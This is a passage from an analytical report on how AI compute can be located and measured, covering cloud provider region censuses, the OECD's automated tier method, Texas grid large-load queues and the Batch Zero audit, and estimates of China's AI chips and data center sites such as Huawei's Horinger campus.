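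The data for South America have a similar problem. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a V100 region in 2023, but Brazil is the only South American country in the second census. Providers may have withdrawn their old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips qualified. The second census did include some chips from other companies, whereas the first covered only Nvidia's.

The 2023 table lists 11 GPU regions for the European Union, but the rows for its member countries add up to only nine. The published total seems to include Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, since adding those three countries reproduces every figure in the EU row. The later census counted 27 accelerator regions in the EU. European companies operated only six of the 132 regions worldwide, so adding European providers explains at most a third of the increase from nine to 27. The rest must come from new offerings by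 the original six providers or from the longer list of chips.

Readers have also overinterpreted the results. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the 32 countries as the only ones with data centers that provide the compute "essential for advanced AI development", and says more than 150 countries have none. But according to ITPro, nine of the 32 had no chips suited to training, and a search of nine companies' catalogs cannot establish that a country has no AI data centers.

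In the first census, Finland was in the Compute Desert because its only cloud region offered none of the five GPUs. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

### The OECD's automated version

In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed the census into a method that the OECD could use to track countries over time. The OECD has since replaced the manual search with software that queries each provider's API, the interface that customers' software uses to order computing. The software retrieves the provider's regions, the servers for rent in each region, and the type of chip in each server.

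The unit counted is now the availability zone, a subdivision of a region that may contain one or more data centers. Counting zones gives more detail, but the totals aren't comparable with the earlier region counts. Each provider also decides how to divide its regions, so the same number of chips could count as one zone or three.

The program covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei, which was in both Oxford censuses, is due to be added later, along with Oracle and the GPU cloud company CoreWeave. Each chip goes into one of four tiers:

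| Tier | What the chip can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia V100 and A10 |
| 3 | Run models only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla M60 |

Fine-tuning means adapting an already trained model, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Zones without GPUs form a fifth group.

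A zone gets the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a few A100s is in Tier 1, and so is a zone full of the much faster B300s. The rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether any training chip is available. But as providers add small numbers of newer chips in more places, zones will look increasingly alike by tier, even if nearly all the new compute goes to a few of them.

For each country, the OECD calculates the share of zones in each tier:

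Share in a tier = zones in that tier ÷ all zones in the country

These shares can be misleading when countries differ in size. The same calculation with the 2023 regions would give Israel 100% for the A100, because its only region had the chip, and the United States 67%, because 18 of its 27 regions did.

The OECD publishes its current figures on the data tab of its page *AI Compute*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* takes its country results from the 2023 census, which it treats as a pilot. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training, four had chips suitable only for running models, and the others had no public cloud AI compute. The paper also counts 101 cloud regions of every kind in OECD countries, which is by coincidence the same as the number of GPU regions the census found worldwide.

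### What the catalogs miss

The largest gap in these lists is private compute. Three of the five biggest sites in Epoch AI's database contain chips owned by companies in neither Oxford census. Amazon and Microsoft own the chips at the other two, but those chips mainly serve a few AI developers. Even if a nearby cloud region offered the same type of chip, its catalog entry would not show that the provider had hundreds of thousands more on one campus.

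This makes the catalogs a poor guide to the American share in particular. The United States had 26 of the 132 accelerator regions at the end of 2024, or about 20%. Richardson and colleagues cite a Synergy Research Group estimate that the country has 54% of the world's compute capacity. That estimate isn't specific to AI, but a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The nine providers' 70% share of the cloud market is a share of spending on all public cloud services, including storage and ordinary web hosting, so they may not have 70% of the AI chips for rent. Copenhagen Economics' *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025) counts more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, including CoreWeave, Cerebras and Lambda. CoreWeave reported having more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2024.

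The censuses also omit some chips at the providers they cover. Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out Google's TPUs in 2023 for "logistical reasons", although they thought TPUs were probably a significant fraction of all AI compute. The OECD includes TPUs, but its full list contains neither the H20 nor any of Huawei's Ascend chips. Ascends are probably absent because the program does not yet query Huawei. The H20's absence is more surprising, since the program does query Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Those companies may keep their H20s for their own services or offer them under a name that the software doesn't recognize.

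Region lists also give only approximate locations. Providers name a region after a nearby city or a wider area, and its data centers may be some distance apart. This rarely matters for a map of countries, but a grid planner could not use the list to find the substation that supplies the chips.

### What the method does well

Site-by-site research depends on news reports, permits and clear satellite images, which are much easier to get in Texas than in many other places. A cloud catalog has the same format for every country. Anyone with a customer account can check an entry, and the OECD can repeat the search regularly with little effort. Searching the catalogs also finds deployments that are too small for Epoch AI's database. For a country such as Peru or Thailand, the catalogs may be the only systematic evidence.

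Region lists are most useful for finding out what customers can rent within a particular country. The NZ Herald describes Qhala, a Kenyan startup that is building a language model for African languages. It rents compute outside Africa, and its employees do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data transfers are faster. A company in the Compute Desert can therefore still get access to compute, but the distance makes Qhala's work slower and less convenient.

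Some customers cannot use a foreign region. One of the experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that European organizations, including public bodies, needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe. Such an organization can see from the catalogs which European regions offer an H100, but it has to ask the provider how many are available.

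## What do utility connection requests reveal about where compute will go?

A company that wants to build a large data center usually has to request power long before the chips arrive. Utilities and grid operators keep lists of these requests, called large-load queues (a "load" is anything that draws electricity). These queues show future sites earlier than satellite images or cloud catalogs do, but much of the capacity in them will probably never be built. In mid-2026, requests to connect data centers to the Texas grid totaled more than 400 GW, about 20 times the total facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

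### From an inquiry to a running site

Procedures differ between utilities, but most requests go through similar steps:

1. The developer tells the local utility where it wants power, how much, and by when.
2. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load, and what the utility would have to build.
3. The developer signs an agreement and posts a deposit or other financial security.
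4. The utility builds the connection while the developer builds the data center.
5. The grid operator allows the site to draw power, which the industry calls energization.

An inquiry is very weak evidence that a data center will be built. In Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line for a grid connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*). A study takes more effort, but it mainly shows whether the grid could serve the site. A deposit is better evidence because the developer has something to lose, and binding contracts with builders are better still.

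Even after a site is approved to energize, it may use less power than it requested. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, reported in its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) that it had approved 9,042 MW of large loads to energize, but the highest monthly consumption of each site added up to only 3,883 MW, or 43%. (The slide dates that measurement to March 2025, but the presentation is from March 2026, so the year is probably a misprint.) Some approved sites had not started, and others were still increasing their consumption. The approved loads also include cryptocurrency mines and factories, so AI's share is smaller than either total.

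Large-load queues are easy to confuse with the better-known queues of power plants waiting to connect, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveys in its *Queued Up* reports. In Texas the two are almost the same size. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the state senate, lists 474 GW of large loads and 463 GW of power plants and batteries. Solar farms and batteries make up about 72% of the 463 GW, and their locations are weak evidence of where anyone will put chips. Berkeley Lab has followed power plants for long enough to find that developers complete less than a fifth of the capacity they request. The surge in large loads is too recent for a reliable completion rate.

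### How the Texas queue reached 474 GW

The Texas queue held 38 GW in September 2022, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* by LLI Radar, an anonymous tracker that compiles ERCOT's presentations. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives 63 GW for the end of 2024 and 226 GW for November 2025. Billo (2026), in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, reported 438 GW to ERCOT's board at the start of June, up from about 410 GW in the April edition. The 474 GW that Vegas presented in July is more than five times the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

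Much of the jump in early 2026 came from 137 submissions in Texas for a total of about 140 GW by 2036. They averaged just over 1 GW each, nearly as much as the whole Stargate site in Abilene.

Data centers account for about 90% of the power in the queue, according to Vegas, but only about 70% of the projects, according to Cobler. Their share of power is higher because they ask for more than the typical factory or cryptocurrency mine does. Operators don't separate AI from other computing, though requests of a gigawatt are hard to explain without AI.

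### Batch Zero

ERCOT used to study each project separately. After a developer finished its study, another data center would apply nearby and change which power lines the area needed. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Update* (2026) shows that each new study invalidated the results of the one before. Cobler reports that the system was built for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025 and another 198 in the first quarter of 2026.

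In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a one-time combined study called Batch Zero, which covers loads of 75 MW or more that already have certain technical studies. Each project is to get an allocation in megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032, along with its share of the costs. A developer that asked for 1,000 MW could therefore get less, or get it later. ERCOT has to deliver the results by April 9, 2027, and expects to publish the final transmission plan that fall.

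A project can enter as a "base load", which means that earlier studies have in effect reserved capacity for it, or as a "studied load", which competes for what remains. Vegas gave a preliminary count for July 28. The averages here come from dividing the power by the number of projects:

| Status | Projects | GW | Average MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
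| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 430 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |

The excluded projects account for 59% of the power. They may return in a later batch, so exclusion doesn't prove that a project wasn't serious. But a map that weighted every request equally would consist mostly of projects that had not completed the necessary studies.

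Projects without a qualifying study are on average twice as large as the base loads. One reason may be that newer campuses are bigger, as the recent submissions suggest. Entering 1,000 MW on a form is also as easy as entering 100 MW, so a developer with no fixed plan has little reason to ask for less.

A dynamic model describes how a site's equipment would react to grid disturbances, such as a sudden drop in voltage. ERCOT (2026), a presentation to the state regulator in August, reports that about 18% of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable at first. Developers had 24 days to correct the others. Some of the failures may reflect inexperience with a new requirement, so a rejected model is weaker evidence of speculation than a missing study is.

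Applicants whose loads are studied also have to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. That should discourage the least serious applicants, such as someone who owns only an option on some farmland, but it is very little for a company that intends to fill the campus. Abilene has about 350 GPUs per megawatt of total facility power. Even at $30,000 each, a typical price for the older H100, those GPUs would cost more than $10 million per megawatt, so the deposit is less than half a percent of the chip bill. A well-funded company could still reserve several sites and build on one.

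### The governor's audit and the pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the connection process, and ERCOT postponed its classifications the same day. Projects that break state law or the grid's rules must be denied a connection, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The governor's office later described the order as a pause on all pending data center requests, according to the law firm Seyfarth. In practice, ERCOT stopped giving final approval to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The pause held back 17 that had finished every other ERCOT step, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect. In April, 157 data centers and mines of that size were waiting, totaling about 8.8 GW.

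The pause matters for maps of running compute as well as for forecasts. Epoch AI estimated that the last two buildings at Abilene started operating on November 1, in the middle of the pause. If the site's existing approval covered its full power, the pause would not have affected them, but ERCOT doesn't publish approvals by site, so outsiders can't easily check. For any other large Texas site due to open in the autumn, a finished building in a satellite image is weaker evidence of operation than it would have been a year earlier.

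On September 3, ERCOT sent utilities a provisional list of the projects in Batch Zero, subject to the audit. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) mentions that some projects submitted as already energized did not qualify as such, so even the most advanced category in the applications needed checking.

One part of the audit checks whether the roughly 300 projects in Batch Zero meet the entry rules. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that the other part collects information on effects on local communities and also covers the medium-sized sites. Together, the two parts cover the more than 400 data centers mentioned by Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*.

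The first part is more useful for judging which projects are real. Developers seeking base-load status without having energized had in many cases only attested, by a legal declaration, that they had a customer, a builder and the equipment with the longest delivery times. ERCOT can now ask for the documents behind these declarations:

- purchase orders and delivery schedules for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
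- contracts with a general contractor and a substation builder
- a binding contract with the company that will use the power, if the developer won't use it itself
- a letter of credit or bank statement for the financial security

ERCOT can also inspect sites that want power before April 2027. Projects that fail or don't respond lose their place in Batch Zero, but developers first get a chance to explain any inconsistency.

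ERCOT's audit results are due on December 10, 2026, and the regulator is to discuss them a week later. Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reports that ERCOT had not released them as of December 7. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first group of large data centers won't move forward before the middle of the month. The number of megawatts that fail the audit may not match the number that never get built, because a project could be disqualified over a missed deadline, and one with a complete file could still lose its financing next year.

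### Why the queues are too large

The audit tests projects one at a time, but a genuine project can also inflate the queue. A developer that needs one campus may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can get power soonest. If it files a 1 GW request in each of Texas, Ohio and Virginia, the three queues together grow by 3 GW. Texas now requires applicants for studied loads to disclose "substantially similar" requests, which should help ERCOT find duplicates. An analyst who adds up public totals from different states cannot remove the duplicates.

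Other applicants never intend to run a data center. Cobler cites Matthew Boms, the director of a Texas energy trade group, who describes speculators joining the queue to profit from a "gold rush" without doing the work to finance and build anything. A place in the queue raises the value of a parcel of land, which the speculator can then sell to a developer. If a hyperscaler buys the land, the request is a good guide to where compute will go, but most speculators presumably don't find such a buyer.

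Figures from Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas and much of West Texas, show how far the total can shrink. Utility Dive reported that Oncor executives told investors in August that the company had 298 GW of requests, up from 289 GW three months earlier. Oncor had included about 127 GW in the load forecast it sent to ERCOT earlier in the year. About 44 GW, or 15% of the requests, then qualified for Batch Zero.

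Oncor plans to invest $47.5 billion, but that doesn't include what it would have to build even for the 44 GW of Batch Zero projects. Any such spending will enter the plan in 2027 at the earliest. The omission isn't a sign that Oncor doubts the projects, since the study first has to establish which lines are necessary.

Comparisons between utilities depend on which stage of the connection process each one reports. CenterPoint, the Houston utility, expected about 14 GW to qualify for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). That figure is reasonably comparable to Oncor's 44 GW. AEP Texas, which serves parts of the state's south and west, reports 41 GW of contracted additions (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*). A contract isn't the same as a place in Batch Zero, so the 41 GW does not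 show that AEP Texas will get almost as much new load as Oncor.

Data center requests to AEP Ohio, the utility in the Columbus area, fell by more than half after reserving power became more expensive. The utility had about 30 GW of requests when state regulators approved new terms in July 2025. These required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. The 57% drop is close to the 59% that Texas excluded from Batch Zero by different means, but it would be rash to discount requests everywhere by the same share. The remaining 13 GW was still almost four times the existing data center capacity that JLL counted in Columbus at the end of 2025, and some of it may never be built either.

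### Forecasts built on requests

Grid operators can't ignore the queue, because power lines take years to build. They add some of the requests to their demand forecasts, so errors in the requests carry over into the forecasts. ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026 had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record, with large loads accounting for over 250 GW. Cobler reports that ERCOT considers the forecast wrong because so many data centers had requested connections prematurely.

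Texas also seems unlikely to add power plants fast enough to supply all the large loads in the forecast. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. Even if it added that much every year, it would have about 140 GW more by 2032, little more than half of those loads. Much of that capacity would be solar, which produces nothing at night, when data centers still need power. Developers could build some of their own plants, but they would probably struggle to close a gap of more than 100 GW in six years.

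ERCOT plans to use the Batch Zero classifications in its long-term forecast, and recommends delaying the forecast until it has verified the base loads. Using the classifications would discount requests by how far they have progressed, instead of reducing all of them by the same percentage. This is clearly better for mapping, because a uniform cut of 80% would leave each region's share unchanged, even if one region had signed construction contracts and another had only submitted forms.

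### Ireland and the federal rules

A connection queue can be small because the grid lacks capacity, even when many companies want to build. From late 2021, Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin because the local grid was short of capacity. In December 2025 the national regulator set new terms, which require large new data centers to provide generation or storage on or near the site to match their electricity demand. Dublin's connection requests from the years between therefore understate companies' interest in building there. Some of those companies presumably applied to other grid operators instead.

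In the United States, states and regional grid operators have mostly set their own rules. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for loads above 20 MW. Its commissioners have since unanimously approved orders on the subject, according to *Large Load Development*, a page by Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards on the Texas grid. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because the grid lies almost entirely within the state. National totals will therefore continue to combine Texas figures with others collected under different rules.

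### What the queues leave out

ERCOT publishes its queue only as totals, which LLI Radar attributes to a market rule. Its presentations split the totals by size, type of project, utility and zone. ERCOT merges any category that has fewer than five customers with others to protect the customers' data. Readers therefore can't see which company made a request or for which site. The audit will collect contracts with the companies that will use the power, but the public report may not name them. ERCOT has said only a confidential version of the community report will identify projects that didn't respond.

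Developers don't have to specify in a connection request which chips a site will contain, and they may not know yet. Converting the requested power into compute therefore requires a guess about the chips, as with Google's Omaha buildings, and those chips may not be on sale yet.

Connection requests can leave out sites with their own power plants. ERCOT says that facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside its process, though they may have to register with the state regulator. Such sites become more attractive as the wait for a connection grows. This biases the data, because the developers in the greatest hurry, who are probably among the most likely to build, have the strongest reason to avoid the queue. Gas turbines still need air permits, which can reveal some of these sites.

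### Which stage to use as evidence

For the next few months, ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments are probably the best public evidence. Since February 2026 every large load has had to go through one, five to eight months before it first draws power. The assessment for the last quarter of 2026 covered 3.9 GW, and Billo splits this by the zones that ERCOT uses for weather:

| Zone | Large load expected in late 2026 (MW) |
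|---|---|
| North (along the Oklahoma border) | 1,889 |
| North Central (includes Dallas) | 841 |
| South Central (includes Austin and San Antonio) | 518 |
| Far West (includes Midland and Odessa) | 350 |
| West (includes Abilene) | 300 |

Almost half of the power was for the thinly populated North zone, more than twice as much as for the zone with the state's main data center market. The coastal zone around Houston had none. This fits the pattern of large campuses being built outside established markets. But the data cover a single quarter, and one or two big projects could account for most of the North figure. The table also includes loads other than data centers, and its dates precede the governor's pause.

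ERCOT expected another 2 GW in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 6.9 GW in the second. Together with the late-2026 loads, that makes about 12.7 GW over nine months, less than 3% of the queue. The sites may not use all of that power at once, but their location by zone is fairly dependable.

Once the audit is out, the verified base loads should be usable in longer-term forecasts as evidence of which region compute will be built in. A project with a builder, a power customer and equipment on order could still be canceled, but its owner would lose money by moving it. The 114 GW of studied loads show where developers would like to build if the grid allows it. They are much weaker evidence until ERCOT allocates the power in 2027. Maps of future compute should leave out requests that have no study.

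Even the later stages identify only a zone or a utility's territory. To find the campus, an analyst needs the permits and satellite images that Epoch AI uses. The queue can then help the analyst check for missed sites. If the assessments show 1.9 GW about to start in the North zone and the known construction sites there account for only 1 GW, the analyst has good reason to look for another site.

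## How well can AI compute in China be observed?

Outsiders have a rough idea of how many AI chips China has, but can place only a small share of them at specific sites. China has few records comparable to American air permits and grid connection queues that foreign analysts can easily use. Chinese officials and companies publish a great deal about computing, but seldom in a form that converts cleanly to H100e.

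### Racks, zones and unnamed chips

Chinese announcements often describe a data center by its racks, its operations per second or the money invested in it. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) mentions a deal in the city of Jixi to spend 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion) on a data center that uses only Chinese suppliers. The sum covers an unknown mix of buildings and chips. A rack count is no better, because a rack may draw 5 kilowatts or more than 100.

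Superlatives are common too. According to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), the energy company Envision has completed what it calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. "Largest" could refer to floor area, power or compute, and the claim means something very different in each case.

Some statistics cover a whole development zone. The Horinger New Area, also in Inner Mongolia, has a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%, but this is an average, so Huawei's campus there could be fuller or emptier.

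Company accounts are less useful for observing AI compute in China than in the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators, and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. It also finds that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The Top500 ranking cannot make up for this because Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022.

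Anyone with restricted Nvidia chips has a reason not to disclose them, but some plans have become public. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes one project that would have about 80,500 of the chips. Such plans show what developers wanted to buy, but not whether they got the chips.

### What an official exaflop total counts

China's national compute totals are usually given in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 at 16-bit precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for the same year, but at 32-bit precision. The target is part of "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a state program to build data centers in regions with plenty of energy.

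These numbers do not mean that China beat its target by a factor of 2.6, because how much a chip adds to a compute total depends on the numerical precision used. An H100 performs about 990 teraflops (trillion operations per second) at 16 bits but only 67 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it adds almost 15 times as much to a 16-bit total as to a 32-bit one.

Some totals also include computing that has little to do with AI. An early edition of the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, put national computing power at 135 exaflops, including general-purpose servers. (The summary of the English translation gives the figure in "Exabytes", a unit of storage, which must be a slip.)

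H100e is an 8-bit measure, so even a 16-bit total for AI chips alone needs converting. At 16 bits, 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s. That would be a fair estimate in H100e if every chip were twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and if officials had added up peak speeds without sparsity. Outsiders can't check either condition because the official total doesn't include a list of chips.

Published capacity figures often omit the number format. Tom's Hardware reports that a data center in Xinjiang provides "24,000 PetaFLOPS", which is said to equal about 12,000 H100s. That is right if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, but if it is for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the site has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

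The latest national total is ambiguous in the same way. A reader's comment on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a government speech that put AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that was measured at 16 bits, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, and China doubled its compute in six months, although the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for that date. If it was measured at 8 bits, it equals about 795 exaflops at 16 bits, or 800,000 H100s, and compute had barely grown since June. Neither reading is very believable, and the definition may have changed in some other way.

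### Which buildings at Horinger are running

Outsiders can estimate AI compute considerably better for a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They left out the North Zone because it has few cooling towers, so they assumed it doesn't contain powerful AI chips. They estimated an IT power capacity of 286 MW from the cooling equipment on four buildings in the West and South zones.

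They then had to work out which buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database record for the site, gives the evidence for each date:

| Date | Evidence | Thousand H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1: colored smears on cooling fans | 19 | 42 |
| March 5, 2026 | Building 1: water vapor; Building 4: a crane and no vapor | 19 | 42 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4: colored smears and parked cars | 41 | 87 |
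| August 18, 2026 | Building 5: colored smears | 81 | 170 |
| December 22, 2026 (estimate) | Building 2: local completion filing, plus three months | 104 | 216 |
| February 17, 2028 (estimate) | Building 6: construction times of similar buildings | 141 | 351 |

The smears show that fans are spinning, as at Meta's site in Utah. Water vapor above a cooling tower is a sign that it is removing heat. Cars are weaker evidence on their own, but at Building 4 they were parked between the main building and its backup generators, where construction work had previously taken place.

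Building 4 at Horinger shows why it helps to check all these clues. It was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until 15 months later. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers another campus, instead assumes that each building started operating three months after it was structurally complete. Applied to Building 4, that rule would have given a start date about a year too early. The VNET campus is listed as larger, with 123,000 H100e, but the evidence that its buildings are running is weaker.

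Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* notes that in December 2025 some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in Hebei province had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle.

None of this evidence shows how full the buildings are. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of every building at Horinger by the zone's 76% rack occupancy rate, which reduces the 286 MW to about 216 MW. Its projection for Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, likewise counts only 76,000. Applying the zone's average to Huawei's own AI buildings is a big assumption. The site would have about 107,000 H100e if the three running buildings were full, and about 53,000 if they were half full.

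Building 5 is another source of uncertainty. It added an estimated 83 MW in August 2026, almost as much as Buildings 1 and 4 together. Either it has far more cooling than they do, despite the similar design, or the estimate is too high. About half of the site's estimated current compute depends on that figure.

To estimate the number of chips from the power figure, Cottier and Bye assumed that chips enter service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, and the total for both types is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

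### Is it 7% of Colossus 2?

The study's headline finding was that Horinger has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. But Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e in late November, and the 81,000 H100e already running at Horinger is only 5.5% of that. The 104,000 expected at Horinger in December would be 7%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the study's comparison explicitly uses the 81,000.

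A change in the estimate for Colossus 2 explains the difference better. In August, Epoch AI put that site at 1,112,000 H100e. By that estimate, Horinger had 7.3% as much compute, so Colossus 2 was 13.7 times as large, which matches the study's "about 14 times". The estimate for Colossus 2 then rose by a third. Even the top of Horinger's confidence interval is less than a tenth of the newer figure, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

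Building 6 won't close much of the gap. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 for the buildings now running. At Omaha and Nusajaya, by contrast, newer chips provide much more compute per megawatt. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, is slower than the 910C and has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans, Huawei shrank the silicon in each chip, probably because China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produces too many defects on larger pieces.

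The projection of 388,000 H100e for the VNET campus in 2027 assumes that new buildings will have the same compute per megawatt as the existing ones, which are thought to use the 910C. At the ratio projected for Horinger's Building 6, the campus would reach only about 250,000 H100e.

### Chips without an address

Another way to measure China's compute is to count the chips that reached it. The ChinaTalk article estimates each source of supply through about the end of 2025:

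| Source | Thousand H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |

The first three add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Legal imports are the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts give some idea of their Chinese sales. The smuggling estimate comes from 200,000 runs of a simulation, each of which draws every uncertain input at random from a plausible range. News of a plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

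Including remote access, the total is about 2.8 million. A companion article that started from the compute Chinese AI models need arrived at nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be partly luck.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts it at 805,000. Both are among the higher estimates. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, together equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor in most leading AI chips. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory and smuggling in more, and its output would be much lower with Chinese memory alone.

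The number of chips Huawei has sold also limits how many can be at the sites. It had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had 11% of the stock by August, which is plausible for a flagship campus. The VNET campus would have about 160,000 more if Epoch AI is right about its chips. That would still leave around 640,000 unaccounted for, enough to fill five or six more sites like Horinger.

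Zhangbei supposedly uses Nvidia's H20. Its 32,000 H100e would take more than 200,000 H20s, about one in seven of those ChinaTalk estimates China bought. Zhangbei has almost the same IT power as Horinger, 169 MW, but only 40% of the compute.

Together, Horinger, VNET Bayin and Zhangbei have 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million in China at the end of 2025. Their share of today's total must be smaller, because Huawei has kept producing chips. Smuggled chips are even harder to locate, because an analyst who assumes that a Chinese data center contains Ascend chips would not notice a hall full of smuggled B200s.

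A change in US export policy could quickly make these estimates obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so this would add about 3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI compute.

### Testing 2.5 GW for 2030

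Xie and colleagues, who used public evidence to inventory AI-oriented sites, project that China will have 2.5 GW of AI capacity in 2030. Three campuses would account for a large part of that by early 2028. Epoch AI projects 700 MW of IT power at VNET Bayin in late 2027 and 351 MW at Horinger in early 2028, and Zhangbei already has 169 MW. Together, the three would have 1.2 GW of IT power, or roughly 1.5 to 1.7 GW with cooling and other overhead.

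Bloomberg reported on July 20, 2026, that Z.AI, the Chinese AI developer formerly known as Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese-made chips and had begun to use part of it. If the whole site comes into use, it and the other three sites would total about 2.5 GW, not counting any other AI data center in China. Baxtel's *China Data Center Market* also lists a reported plan by DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, for 1 GW in Ulanqab.

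The Z.AI report warrants some caution. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* says Bloomberg's source was one person familiar with the matter. Investors took the news seriously, as Chang (2026) shows in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, but their reaction doesn't confirm that the chips are there. The location is undisclosed, so outside observers can't count the chillers. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, notes that a building of this size takes less time to build than to fill.

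The arithmetic supports James. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so using a full gigawatt would take about 660,000 chips, or 44% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Z.AI could also buy from other Chinese designers, but they are much smaller. James reports that Z.AI runs several clusters of 10,000 chips each. Five of those would need about 75 MW.

The 2.5 GW projection looks too low even without Z.AI. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 GW of IT power. At Zhangbei's ratio, the H20s would need another 1.2 GW. Some of these chips may be in storage, and the ratios are rough. But China had probably acquired enough chips by the end of 2025 to use more than the 2.5 GW projected for 2030, not counting smuggled ones. Huawei's 2026 production would need over 2 GW more.

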